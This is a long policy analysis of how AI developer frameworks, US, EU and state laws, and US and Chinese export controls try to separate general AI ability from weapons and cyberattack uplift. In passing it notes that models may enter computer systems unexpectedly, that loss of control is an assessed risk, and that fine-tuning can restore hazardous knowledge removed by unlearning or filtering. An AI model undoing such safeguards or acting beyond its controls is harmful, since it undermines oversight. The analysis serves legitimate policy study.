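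Critics disagree about whether this is too much regulation or too little. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute called it a "de facto licensing regime", while Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable rules, objected that only technology companies know what the rulebook contains. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) accepts the basic design but criticises the NSA's power to both set the standard and decide who meets it. It recommends that federally funded research centres check the assessments and that the government publish criteria for trusted partners. These measures would catch some mistakes without revealing the test.

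A separate White House accord covers six companies rather than a class of models. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on 3 December to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. The companies' controls are meant to stop models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. This aim concerns what a model does by itself, so a company could meet it even if its model gave a good deal of help to customers who wanted to carry out attacks.

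### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to general-purpose models whose training, including later fine-tuning, took more than $10^{26}$ operations. Its heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, who must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report on the risks of each new model when they release it.

At this later stage, the law refers to weapons in its definition of catastrophic risk. It defines this as a material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident involving one of a few kinds of conduct. These include expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and a cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight.

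SB 53 also sets a baseline by excluding information that people can get in substantially similar form from a public source other than a foundation model, the law's term for a general-purpose model. A developer can therefore cite a textbook but not a competitor's chatbot. This avoids the problem in the gpt-oss comparison, where one company's release can make the next look harmless.

Under SB 53, the state can seek penalties of up to $1 million if a large developer breaks its own published framework, but it can't block a release. This gives thresholds such as High and CB-1 some legal force, although the developers wrote them and may change them if they publish the new version and explain why.

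New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the law close to California's, which also focuses on large developers and very large models. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, while California normally gives 15 days. Neither law exempts open-weight models.

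### The European Union

The EU's AI Act sets its threshold ten times lower. It presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses *systemic risk*, if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. The developer of a model above the threshold can argue that the model's capabilities pose no such risk, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities do.

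A common estimate of training compute is six operations for each parameter and each token:

$$C \approx 6 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{tokens}.$$

The largest version of Evo 2, a genome model whose developers withheld some viruses from its training data, has 40 billion parameters and learned from about 9.3 trillion units of DNA. Training it took about $2.2 \times 10^{24}$ operations, less than a quarter of the European threshold and about a forty-fifth of California's. A size threshold can therefore miss a specialised biology model and still catch a far larger model used mostly to write emails. It is still useful because a developer can calculate the number of operations before training begins, when nobody can yet test the model.

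Once a model counts as a systemic risk, its developer must evaluate it, reduce the risks, secure the weights and report serious incidents. A code of practice from July 2025 gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply. It names four risks to assess in every such model: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive cyber capability; loss of control over the model; and harmful manipulation. For weapons and cyberattacks, developers following the code assess whether a model significantly lowers the barriers for malicious actors or increases the damage they can do. Under European law, models are therefore selected by size and then assessed for uplift.

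Companies that sign the code commit not to release a model unless they judge its systemic risks acceptable, taking safeguards into account. The Commission can also order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model, a stronger power than either state law grants.

Developers of free, open-source models are exempt from some of the technical documentation requirements that apply to others. The exemption ends if the model poses systemic risk, so a very large open model faces the same safety duties as a hosted one. Its developer may find those duties harder to meet without the safeguards that hosting makes possible.

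### The rules side by side

| Rule | Trigger | What it restricts | Are open weights treated differently? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's High and Critical levels | Uplift or capability in biology and chemistry, mostly capability in cyber | Launch until safeguards are sufficient; at Critical, development too | Same levels, but OpenAI tested gpt-oss after malicious fine-tuning |
| Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 | Uplift to people with basic training, or to stronger actors | Release without matching safeguards | Claude models are hosted only |
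| Google DeepMind's critical capability levels | Uplift large enough to add severe expected harm | Release without an adequate response to the risk | No separate level |
| US order of June 2026 | Score on a classified cyber test | Nothing by law; voluntary government access for up to 30 days | The order makes no distinction, but the reported framework leaves them out |
| US request on GPT-5.6 | Never made public | Public launch, for 13 days | Not applicable, as the models were hosted |
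| California's SB 53 | More than $10^{26}$ operations, with heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | No release ban; duties to publish, follow a framework and report incidents | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers of very large models | No release ban; similar duties, with faster incident reports | No |
| EU AI Act | Presumption above $10^{25}$ operations, open to rebuttal | Supply without risk assessment and mitigation; the Commission can order withdrawal | Lighter paperwork, unless the model poses systemic risk |

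## How does export law separate general from weapons technology?

Export officials were separating civil technology from weapons technology long before large AI models existed, and they do it in several ways. They list weapons separately from other goods. When a technology has both uses, they control only the part that gives a product its dangerous performance. They can also control an ordinary item because of how the buyer will use it. Most published information is exempt, but the United States treats information about nuclear weapons as secret in itself.

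Export controls based on purpose carry over to AI fairly well, but the test for identifying the dangerous part of a technology does not, because a developer usually can't identify which part of a model's weights helps with weapons.

### Separate lists for weapons and dual-use goods

In the United States, the State Department licenses exports of everything on the US Munitions List under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses dual-use exports under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). *Part 734* of the EAR leaves items controlled exclusively under the ITAR to the State Department, and certain technology for producing nuclear material to the Energy Department.

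The EAR apply to nearly everything else in the country. BIS keeps a Commerce Control List of specific items, from machine tools to toxins. Items that are subject to the EAR but not on the list are labelled EAR99, and most of them need no licence unless the buyer, destination or purpose is a problem. A general-purpose model is EAR99 unless an entry on the list describes it. Entry 4E091, created in January 2025, described the weights of some models.

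Other countries make a similar division. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 states coordinate their export controls, has one list of munitions and another of dual-use goods and technologies. EU Regulation 2021/821 makes a dual-use list binding throughout the EU, while each member state licenses its own arms exports. The regulation defines dual-use items as those with both civil and military uses, which would easily cover a general-purpose model. But an exporter normally needs a licence only if the item is also on the list, or if there is reason to think it will be used in a weapons programme.

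A munitions list classifies an item by what it is. Under the ITAR, an item's intended use after export does not by itself decide whether it belongs on the list. For example, a missile stays on the list even if the buyer is a museum, and a laptop is not added because a general uses it to plan an attack.

The ITAR also cover *technical data*, which is information needed to design, build or operate a listed weapon. The definition excludes general scientific, mathematical and engineering principles commonly taught in schools and universities, so it roughly separates enabling capabilities from specific weapons assistance. A model's lesson on fluid dynamics would not be controlled under the ITAR, but its instructions for making a listed nerve agent could be, unless they were already public.

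Officials can move items between the lists. BIS's *Part 772*, which defines the terms used in the EAR, describes a "600 series" of munitions entries on the Commerce Control List. Some of these items used to be on the Munitions List. The division between the lists therefore depends partly on decisions about which department should handle an item, as well as on how military the item is.

### "Required" technology

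When the dual-use list controls a product, it often also controls the technology for making that product, but only the technology that is *required*. BIS defines this as the portion "peculiarly responsible" for reaching or exceeding the controlled performance, characteristics or functions. The Wassenaar and EU lists use nearly the same test.

The definition includes the example of a product that is controlled if it runs at 400 MHz or more. With technologies A, B and C, a manufacturer can make a version that runs at no more than 399 MHz. Adding technologies D and E brings it to 400 MHz. Only D and E are "required", so the control on the product does not extend to A, B and C.

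"Required" is therefore narrower than "necessary". The manufacturer in the example needs all five technologies to make the controlled product, but A, B and C are also used to make the uncontrolled one. Similarly, an attacker needs general programming skill to carry out a cyberattack, but the same skill is used to write hospital booking software. The definition would support leaving such a skill uncontrolled if someone could identify the equivalent of D and E.

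To find that equivalent, let $p$ be a model's score on some weapons-related test and $c$ the score at which control begins. If the model consists of a general part $G$ and a removable part $M$, then $M$ is the required part when

$$p(G) < c \leq p(G + M).$$

Suppose, for illustration, that export controls apply to models that score 70 or more on a test, and that a model might score 55 without $M$ and 80 with it. The developer could then export $G$ and apply for a licence for $M$. The reserved parameters in Shilov's experiments and the modules in Roland's come closest to such an $M$, because the developer can delete them and keep a working general model.

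An ordinary model has no such division, because training adjusts the same parameters on every subject. The manufacturer in BIS's example can export the drawings for A, B and C and keep those for D and E at home, but a developer that sends a customer an ordinary model's weights sends all of its capabilities.

One could instead compare two models and treat whatever the developer added to the second as the required part. If the control level were 100 working exploits on Anthropic's Firefox test, Claude Opus 4.6 would fall below it and Claude Mythos Preview above it. But Anthropic attributes the improvement to general gains. The definition allows different products to share a required technology, so those gains would not be exempt just because they also help with patching software. This approach would therefore control general improvement.

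The comparison can also single out something trivial. A few unrelated examples can restore hazardous abilities that unlearning had suppressed. Those examples would account for the whole increase in the score, even though the model already contained the knowledge. Controlling the examples would be useless, and the model would remain uncontrolled because it scored below the threshold.

A clock speed of 400 MHz is a property of the product, but a model's score on an attack test also depends on its tools, the number of attempts and the skill of the person directing it. A control entry can specify a function instead of a number. BIS gives the example of a military aircraft, for which the required technology is whatever is peculiar to making an aircraft for military use. But "producing exploits" would be a difficult function to isolate in a model, because it depends on the same factors as the test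 score.

### "Specially designed" and the garage door opener

Some entries on the list cover only items that are *specially designed* for a purpose. BIS illustrates the term with equipment that sets off explosive charges by an electrical signal. Somebody could use the signal from a garage door opener to trigger a charge, but the entry doesn't cover the opener, because its short range and simple encoding are not what make a detonating device work well. The entry would cover a device with a longer range, stronger encoding and signals specific to blasting caps.

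The definition of "specially designed" also excludes software that the developer made for general purposes, without knowing of a particular product or type of product it would be used in or with. The developer must be able to show this with documents from the time of development, such as design papers or marketing plans.

A company that trained a model for general programming might well have such documents. But if Anthropic is right that a model can become skilled at attacks without being deliberately trained for them, the exclusion could exempt a model that is very good at attacks. It could also treat two models with the same abilities differently because one developer had a weapons customer in mind. The exclusion is sensible for brackets and cables, whose makers usually know what they are for, but less suitable for models, whose developers discover some of their abilities by testing them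 after training.

### Controls on purpose

With *end-use controls*, regulators don't have to separate a model's general capabilities from its weapons-relevant ones. These controls require a licence based on how an item will be used, even if the item would otherwise need none. A presentation by BIS staff, *EAR Part 744* (Tongele, Johnson and colleagues), calls them "catch-all" controls. The main ones apply to every item subject to the EAR, so they could cover a model, a chip or a laboratory freezer.

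| End use | What the control covers | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Nuclear explosives, nuclear work without international safeguards, and some work, such as isotope separation, even with them | All but 22 excluded countries, which include Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom |
| Missiles and drones | Delivery systems for weapons of mass destruction, and other systems with a range of at least 300 km or an unknown capability | Worldwide for the former, except British and French nuclear delivery; listed countries such as China, Iran and Russia for the rest |
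| Chemical and biological weapons | Developing, producing, stockpiling or maintaining the weapons | Worldwide |
| Military intelligence | Supply to the intelligence organisations of armed forces, or for their military equipment | Ten countries, including China and Russia |

These controls depend on what the exporter knows. BIS's definition of knowledge includes "reason to know" and awareness that something is highly probable, which officials can infer if an exporter deliberately ignores the facts. Under *§ 744.4 Restrictions on certain chemical and biological weapons end-uses*, BIS may also tell a company that particular exports now need a licence because the risk of their use in chemical or biological weapons is unacceptable. Lawyers call a written notice of this kind an *is-informed letter*. BIS may give the notice orally first, but must follow it with a written one within two working days.

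Purpose determines whether an exporter needs a licence, but officials consider something close to uplift when deciding whether to grant it. For chemical and biological weapons, they deny the licence if the export would make a "material contribution" to the weapon. They also consider the recipient country's non-proliferation record and any assurances it gives. An exporter who knows that the buyer is a weapons laboratory needs a licence even for an ordinary office printer, although the printer's contribution may be negligible. For a strong general-purpose model, officials would have to estimate how much the model would add to what the laboratory can already do.

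None of these controls covers cyberattacks in general. A criminal's plan to use a model to steal a hospital's patient records, for example, would match no purpose in the table, though a foreign military-intelligence unit might be covered because of who it is. This gap is serious for AI because cyberattacks are where general ability most clearly turns into uplift.

### Limits on what Americans may do

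An American expert could help a foreign weapons programme without exporting anything, so BIS also restricts the activities of *US persons*. This group includes citizens and permanent residents anywhere, anyone inside the United States, and American companies and their foreign branches. In January 2021, BIS clarified that these restrictions apply even when the items involved are not subject to the EAR.

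The federal rule *§ 744.6 Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"* (eCFR) bars US persons from supporting the same general kinds of programme without a licence. "Support" includes performing any contract, service or employment that the person knows may assist the programme. BIS denies the licence if the help would make a material contribution to a nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapon, and presumes denial for military intelligence. The rule does not apply where another department already requires a licence for the activity or prohibits it, as the Energy Department does for some help with foreign nuclear work.

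Suppose an American engineer takes a job at a foreign biological-weapons laboratory and fine-tunes a Chinese open-weight model on the laboratory's own computers. No American item is involved, but she still needs a licence, which BIS would presumably refuse. This requirement works here because it depends on her job and what she knows about it, so nobody has to decide which part of the model is dangerous.

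### The May 2025 statement on training

On 13 May 2025, BIS (2025) published a policy statement that applied these purpose-based rules to training AI models. It concerns countries under a US arms embargo, including China, and also Macau. A licence may be necessary when somebody knows that a model will serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, and does one of the following:

- exports advanced chips to a company, such as a foreign cloud provider, knowing that it will use them to train models for parties headquartered in those places;
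- transfers chips already abroad to a new user or use, knowing that they will train such models;
- as a US person, provides support or services knowing that they may assist such training.

The statement doesn't set a threshold for the model's size or ability, so it could cover a small model trained on data about pathogens but would not cover a very large one for translating novels. It applies the law during training, before there is a finished model to classify.

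WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on "AI Diffusion" Officially Paused* (2025) describes the statement as communicating BIS's enforcement posture. The statement relies on end-use rules already in the EAR. But BIS also warns in it that it could add foreign companies to the Entity List, its list of parties that need special licences, for training models that *could* support the end uses those rules restrict, even if the companies have broken no rule. The threat therefore covers possible uses as well as known ones, and most capable general-purpose models could support military intelligence in some way.

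The law firm Miller & Chevalier considers the policy potentially broader than the restrictions on model weights that the government was withdrawing at the time. It points out that cloud providers now have notice that Chinese customers may be training models for weapons or military intelligence, so BIS might treat them as knowing this. BIS also forbids exporters to "self-blind" by avoiding facts that would trigger a licence requirement. A cautious provider might therefore turn away all Chinese customers, including one that wants to train a model for hospital scheduling. In practice, the policy would then restrict customers based on where they are headquartered rather than why they are training a model.

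### Published software and technology

Published technology and software are generally outside the EAR. eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* defines them as unclassified technology or software that is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting on a public website is enough, although encryption software and ready-to-use files for making guns have special rules. The Wassenaar and EU lists similarly exclude technology and software in the public domain.

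Posting weights for anyone to download and pass on appears to meet this definition. The weights then fall outside the Commerce Control List and also outside the end-use controls in the table, which cover items subject to the EAR. Those controls therefore don't apply when someone sends a copy of the published file to a foreign laboratory, whatever the sender knows about the laboratory. The restrictions on US persons still apply, because the exclusion for published information limits only the same section's separate rules on helping to make advanced chips.

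The exclusion covers only what the developer has published. If a company publishes the weights but keeps its training methods secret, the methods remain subject to the EAR. A private fine-tuned version held in the United States also remains subject to the EAR, even if the original model is public.

Export law can therefore place more obligations on a careful developer than on one whose release is riskier. Suppose one company gives a biology model only to vetted scientists and forbids them to share it. Because of that restriction, the weights don't count as published, and the EAR still apply. A second company posts an equally capable model for everyone. That release is riskier, but its weights are published and so fall outside the regulations.

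The exclusion for public information makes sense because scientists and programmers could hardly work if they needed permission to discuss what anyone can read, and a licence requirement would not keep that information from a foreign government. If the exclusion is used to measure uplift, the baseline is everything already public. That baseline suits a textbook better than a set of weights, because weights can also perform tasks for whoever has them. Before its developer posts the weights, a new model may be more capable than anything others have, but posting them makes them public and therefore exempt.

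### Restricted Data

Nuclear weapons are the main exception to this freedom to publish. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines *Restricted Data* as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and on the use of that material to produce energy, unless the government has declassified the data or otherwise removed it from the category. On the usual reading, such information is secret from the moment it exists ("born secret", as lawyers call it), even if a private person worked it out without access to government documents.

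The government tried to enforce this reading in 1979, when it persuaded a federal court to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing Howard Morland's article on how a hydrogen bomb works, although Morland said he had relied on unclassified sources. Other people published similar material within months, and the government dropped the case. The higher courts therefore never decided whether the Constitution allows the government to suppress a private person's deductions.

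The "required" test starts from a controlled product and works back to the technology behind it, whereas information can be Restricted Data because of its subject alone. If a model used public physics to work out an important detail of a nuclear bomb, its answer could be Restricted Data even if no human had written it down before. Applying this law takes people who know the secrets and can recognise them, which is partly why Anthropic relied on the NNSA for its list of warning signs.

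The "born secret" approach, which treats information as classified from the moment it is created, would be much harder to extend to biology because so much of the relevant knowledge has lawful uses. If all of it were secret, a graduate student might commit an offence by explaining her experiment.

### Three cases

The table applies these rules to weights that a US developer posts for anyone to download, an answer that a US-hosted model gives to a foreign customer, and a model fine-tuned for a foreign weapons programme. Several entries are interpretations because officials wrote most of the rules with machines and documents in mind.

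| Rule | Downloadable weights | Hosted model's weapon-related answer | Model fine-tuned for a weapons programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munitions list | Unlikely to cover a general-purpose model | Could cover non-public technical data on a listed weapon | Could cover a model built around such data |
| "Required" technology | Hard to apply, as the weights have no separate dangerous part | Can apply to individual passages | Can apply to what fine-tuning added, if the original was below the controlled level |
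| End-use controls on items | Stop applying after publication | Apply if the answer contains technology subject to the EAR and the provider knows its purpose | Apply to unpublished weights, chips and other items if the supplier knows |
| Limits on US persons | Apply to hands-on help; doubtful for posting alone | Apply if the provider knows its service may assist the programme | Apply to Americans who knowingly help |
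| May 2025 statement | Does not restrict posting | Does not cover answering questions | Covers chips and help with training for parties in the stated places |
| Published exclusion | Frees the posted weights | Frees information that is already public | No help while the model stays private |
| Restricted Data | Unclear if the model can work out nuclear secrets | Can cover nuclear-weapons information | Can cover nuclear-weapons data in the model, but nothing biological or chemical |

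Export law leaves the largest gap for the downloadable weights. The "required" test cannot isolate the dangerous part, and publication then removes the whole file from the EAR. The limits on US persons probably do not fill this gap. They cover a service that someone knows *may* assist a weapons programme, but a developer that posts a file for everyone has no particular programme in mind, and the posting is hard to describe as a service to one unknown downloader.

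A hosted model's answer is easier to divide into controlled and uncontrolled parts. Suppose a customer asks for help producing a listed toxin. One paragraph of the answer might explain how to keep equipment sterile, which applies to any laboratory, while another might matter only for producing that toxin. Only the second paragraph would be required technology, and the provider can leave it out and still send the first. Sending controlled technology to a customer abroad is an export of that technology, whether or not access to the model is itself an export.

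If the dangerous paragraph repeats a journal article, it contains published information, even if the customer would never have found or understood the article alone. If the model has worked out a new solution to the customer's problem, the exclusion for published information may not apply. The provider would have to search the literature to tell the difference, which is hard to do when the model answers in seconds.

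The end-use controls also apply only if the provider knows the customer's purpose. When harmful requests are rare, most classifier alarms are false, so a single alarm hardly makes a provider aware of a high probability of a prohibited purpose. A provider that ignored alarms confirmed by a second check might have a harder time claiming ignorance. Better monitoring could therefore increase a provider's legal duties as well as its ability to stop misuse.

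Export law handles the fine-tuned model best, because the purpose is part of the description. American chip suppliers, cloud engineers and consultants who know about the programme would need licences. If the base model could not do the dangerous task, even the "required" test might work, because the fine-tuning would correspond to technologies D and E. Some fine-tuning methods store the changes in a separate file, which officials could control without restricting the base model.

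The rules are much less effective if the programme needs no outside help. A foreign team could download published weights and fine-tune them with its own data on chips it already owns, without any American supplier or employee. The computing could cost as little as it did in Maiwald's experiment.

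## Can export rules pick out dangerous models by size or rank?

Nobody can identify the part of a model's weights that helps with weapons, so the United States and China have both written export rules that cover whole models and use proxies to select them. The American rule of January 2025 selected models by the amount of computing used to train them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) never enforced the rule and deleted its control on models in November 2026. China's draft rule of October 2026 uses computing, the number of parameters and a model's place in public rankings.

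A model's size and rank are easy to check and roughly follow its general ability, but they are poor guides to weapons danger. Both miss small specialised models, and rank also depends on what other developers have released.

### The American control on weights

BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule in the last days of the Biden administration. Most of it concerned how many advanced chips each country could buy, but it also added the weights of some models to the Commerce Control List as entry 4E091. According to a law firm's account on Mondaq, the entry covered models trained with at least $10^{26}$ operations, counting any later fine-tuning. It did not necessarily cover a model's architecture or other code.

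Exporters needed a licence to send such weights to any country, although companies based in a list of favoured countries could receive them without one under certain conditions. BIS would normally refuse licences for countries outside that list. A *foreign direct product rule*, which extends US export law to some foreign goods made with American technology, also made weights trained abroad subject to the EAR if the developer had used certain advanced chips. A company that trained a large enough model in Brazil on such chips would have needed American permission to send the weights to Portugal.

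The entry had three exclusions:

- It did not cover published weights, which are outside the EAR anyway.
- It did not cover a closed model that was less powerful than the most powerful published one, with power measured in training operations.
- It did not cover a closed model built from a published one if the extra training took no more than $10^{25}$ operations, or 10 per cent of the training operations, whichever was higher.

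BIS did not believe that any existing model met these conditions in January 2025, but expected the most advanced ones to do so soon.

### How an open model would have raised the threshold

The second exclusion tied the control to whatever anyone had already published. If $C$ is the number of operations used to train a closed model, and $C_{\text{open}}$ the number used for the most heavily trained open one, the entry covered the closed model only if

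$$C \geq \max(10^{26},\ C_{\text{open}}).$$

The table applies this to two invented closed models. Model A took $1.5 \times 10^{26}$ operations to train and Model B took $4 \times 10^{26}$.

| Operations used for the largest open model | Control begins at | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 \times 10^{25}$ | $10^{26}$ | Needs a licence | Needs a licence |
| $2 \times 10^{26}$ | $2 \times 10^{26}$ | Free | Needs a licence |
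| $5 \times 10^{26}$ | $5 \times 10^{26}$ | Free | Free |

Models A and B are the same in every row. They become free to export because someone else, possibly a company in China, posted a larger model.

This resembles the idea of marginal risk. If a foreign laboratory can download a model as good as Model A, stopping the export of Model A achieves little. But the rule compared operations, which can be a poor measure of ability. Suppose an efficient developer publishes a model that matches Model A on every test but took only $8 \times 10^{25}$ operations. Model A would still need a licence, although anyone could download its equal. Another developer could cause the opposite mistake by spending $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations on a mediocre open model. Model B would then no longer need a licence, even if it were far better than the open model at attacking networks.

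The exclusion would also have worked badly with data filtering. If a developer had removed hazardous biology from the training data of a very large open model, as O'Brien and colleagues did with their small ones, releasing that model would have exempted closed models trained on that biology from the controls.

The allowance for modified open models was generous too. A company could have taken an open model trained with $9.5 \times 10^{25}$ operations, added another $10^{25}$, and exported a private model above the $10^{26}$ threshold without a licence under 4E091. Maiwald and colleagues restored a filtered protein model's knowledge of viruses in at most 20 hours on one H100 chip, or about $7 \times 10^{19}$ operations at the chip's peak speed of roughly $10^{15}$ a second. The allowance was about 140,000 times larger. Their model had only 3 billion parameters, and retraining a leading language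 model would take much more computation, but the allowance still left ample room for dangerous fine-tuning. Only the controls based on purpose would have applied to such a model.

### Eighteen months unenforced, then deletion

In May 2025, under President Trump, BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, but it did not repeal the rule. The Commerce Department told GAO, Congress's audit agency, that the announcement only began the rescission process and that the text would remain in the Code of Federal Regulations until a new rule replaced it.

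BIS sent its AI Action Plan final rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The control on weights was therefore still in the regulations in June, when the government put two Anthropic models under export control.

BIS formally rescinded the 2025 AI Diffusion Rule in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists entry 4E091 and the foreign direct product rule for model weights among the deletions. Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, a newsletter for investors, adds that BIS removed the definition of "model weights" and a warning to cloud providers about training such models for certain foreign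 customers. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026), BIS kept some of the 2025 rule, including a licence exception for manufacturing and the worldwide reach of its foreign direct product rule for advanced chips.

No entry for model weights as such has replaced 4E091, although the controls on purpose still apply to unpublished weights.

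### Controlling chips instead

The November rule restricts remote use of advanced chips, which are an input to AI. Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the best American chips, but they appeared free to rent time on them in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of these chips as data centres there sold computing power to China.

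An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The limit also applies if the supplier spreads the work across data centres that operate as one. If a data centre later starts providing these companies with more computing than the limit allows, whoever holds the chips must get permission.

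The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of chip power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) relays TechCrunch's estimate that this equals about 750 H100 chips. If those chips run at 40 per cent of their peak speed, they perform about $3 \times 10^{17}$ operations a second. Training a model with $10^{26}$ operations would then take

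$$\frac{10^{26}}{3 \times 10^{17}} \approx 3.3 \times 10^{8} \text{ seconds},$$

or more than ten years. The limit is therefore a serious obstacle to training a very large language model on rented chips. But the same chips could train the genome model Evo 2 in about twelve weeks.

BIS says the computing power could be used to train and run models that help with weapons of mass destruction, advanced conventional weapons and cyber-espionage, among other things, but the licence requirement depends on where the customer is based and how much computing it gets. A supplier therefore needs a licence to serve a Shanghai company that wants to translate novels, just as it would for one that wants to design missiles, although BIS reviews applications case by case and could treat the two differently.

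The rule makes one distinction by function. It exempts computing used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops, if the exporter reports the arrangement. These systems must be designed and used exclusively to rank, filter or suggest things. BIS can exempt this narrow, clearly harmless use without defining the dangerous ones. The same approach cannot work for a general-purpose model, because nobody can show that it has only harmless uses.

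The rule may also face a legal challenge. BIS used to advise that providing computing power was not subject to the EAR, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, but Congress has not passed it. BIS now presents the new control as a logical extension of existing ones.

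### China's three thresholds

In June 2026, Chinese officials began private talks with companies including Alibaba and ByteDance about restricting foreign access to the country's best models. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* (2026) reported that the options ranged from simple registration to keeping the most capable future models in the country.

On 16 October, China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and Ministry of Science and Technology published *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), or Announcement 48, in draft. It proposes adding 40 technologies to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. Of these, 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and 5 biology and medicine. Exporters would need a licence for 26 of the 40 and could not export the other 14.

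A large model would fall under the draft if it met any one of three conditions, as ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, explains:

- its training took at least $10^{26}$ operations;
- it has at least two trillion parameters;
- its capability is at a "global leading level", which means the top ten in public evaluations.

The licence requirement would cover the weights and much that Chinese developers of open-weight models usually keep private, such as important intermediate versions of a model, source code, and methods for making training and operation more efficient. The requirement would be broader than the American entry, which concerned the weights.

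The first threshold is the same number as in 4E091 and California's SB 53. No released Chinese model had reached it by 20 October. ChinaTalk cites Epoch AI's estimate that training the largest one took about $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations, a fifth of the threshold.

The second threshold catches models that the first misses because of their design. Many Chinese developers use a *mixture of experts*, in which only a small part of the model is active for each token. The usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token then counts only the active parameters. Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B has 2.4 trillion parameters, of which, as its name indicates, 95 billion are active. To reach $10^{26}$ operations, its developer would have to train it on

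$$\frac{10^{26}}{6 \times 95 \times 10^{9}} \approx 1.75 \times 10^{14}$$

tokens, or 175 trillion. If all its parameters were active, 7 trillion would be enough. By Epoch AI's count, four Chinese models released since mid-2024 have more than two trillion parameters, and several other developers are already above or near one trillion.

The third threshold, a top-ten ranking, is the vaguest. ChinaTalk reports that the ranking could be based on overall performance, particular tasks, number of calls worldwide, safety, training efficiency or something else, and that no particular organisation decides it. A model could therefore need a licence because it is widely used, even if it is mediocre, or because it is among the ten safest in the world.

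### What Chinese companies could still do

China's draft treats a model very differently depending on how it is supplied. ITHome's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026) and Xinhua's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (Xie and Huang, 2026) give the main cases for restricted large models, both reporting the ministry's answers to journalists.

| What the company does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
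| Lets customers abroad use the model through an API, app or website | Outside the control |
| Puts a lightweight version on a user's own device | Outside the control |
| Installs the model abroad | Needs a licence |
| Runs it on the company's own cloud abroad | May get an automatic licence |
| Makes the technology open-source | Automatic licence, almost as soon as the company files |
| Shares technology that is already public | Outside the control |

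The API exemption makes sense if the aim is to protect know-how, because a customer who only sees answers does not receive the weights or the training methods. But an export control with this exemption does much less to prevent misuse, because a foreign attacker could ask a restricted model for help over the internet without anyone needing an export licence. The provider could refuse harmful requests, but the exemption, as the ministry explains it, does not require any safeguards.

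The treatment of open-source releases is even harder to reconcile with preventing misuse, because the developer gives up control of the weights. Officials would at least learn about a release in advance through the automatic licence. According to ChinaTalk, companies have an incentive to publish large models before the rule becomes final, since technology that is already public is exempt.

Registration began immediately. Companies must register before they sell one of the 40 technologies abroad, license it for use abroad or let a foreign owner take control of it. They decide for themselves whether the draft covers their technology. When they register, they state the recipient, destination, intended use and expected value. Exports already under way on 16 October must also be registered. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue that introduced registration alongside a draft, and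 thinks officials want better information before they finalize the list.

The foreign-ownership trigger follows the case of Manus, a Chinese AI company that had moved to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy Manus in December 2025, but a Chinese security review led to the deal's reversal. Under the new rules, officials could treat a similar purchase as a technology export.

The public consultation closed on 15 November. The duty to register lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect.

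### Separate entries for cyber tools and pathogens

China's draft also has entries for particular dangers, which come closer than its general thresholds to separating weapons assistance from general ability. The draft would ban companies from exporting technology for using AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and would require a licence to export technology for AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities. The ministry also says it is adding pathogen-related technology to the prohibited list to protect human life and biological security.

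The two cyber entries roughly match the hospital programmer's requests. A licence could let lawful buyers get tools for finding flaws. Generating malicious code is much closer to an attack, so banning it blocks less legitimate work.

These entries fit a specialised product better than a general-purpose model. A company that sells a tool for making malware knows what it is selling, but a general model might find flaws and write malware simply because it is good at programming. Its weights could then fall under both the general entry for large models, which would allow an automatic licence for publication, and the ban on malicious-code technology. The ministry's answers do not make clear which would apply. If the ban applied, the draft would stop companies from publishing their most capable programming models. If the general entry applied, a developer could publish an attack capability that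 it could not lawfully export as a separate product.

Other entries cover AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves. ChinaTalk places these entries between the controls that protect intellectual property and those that protect state security.

### What the proxies miss

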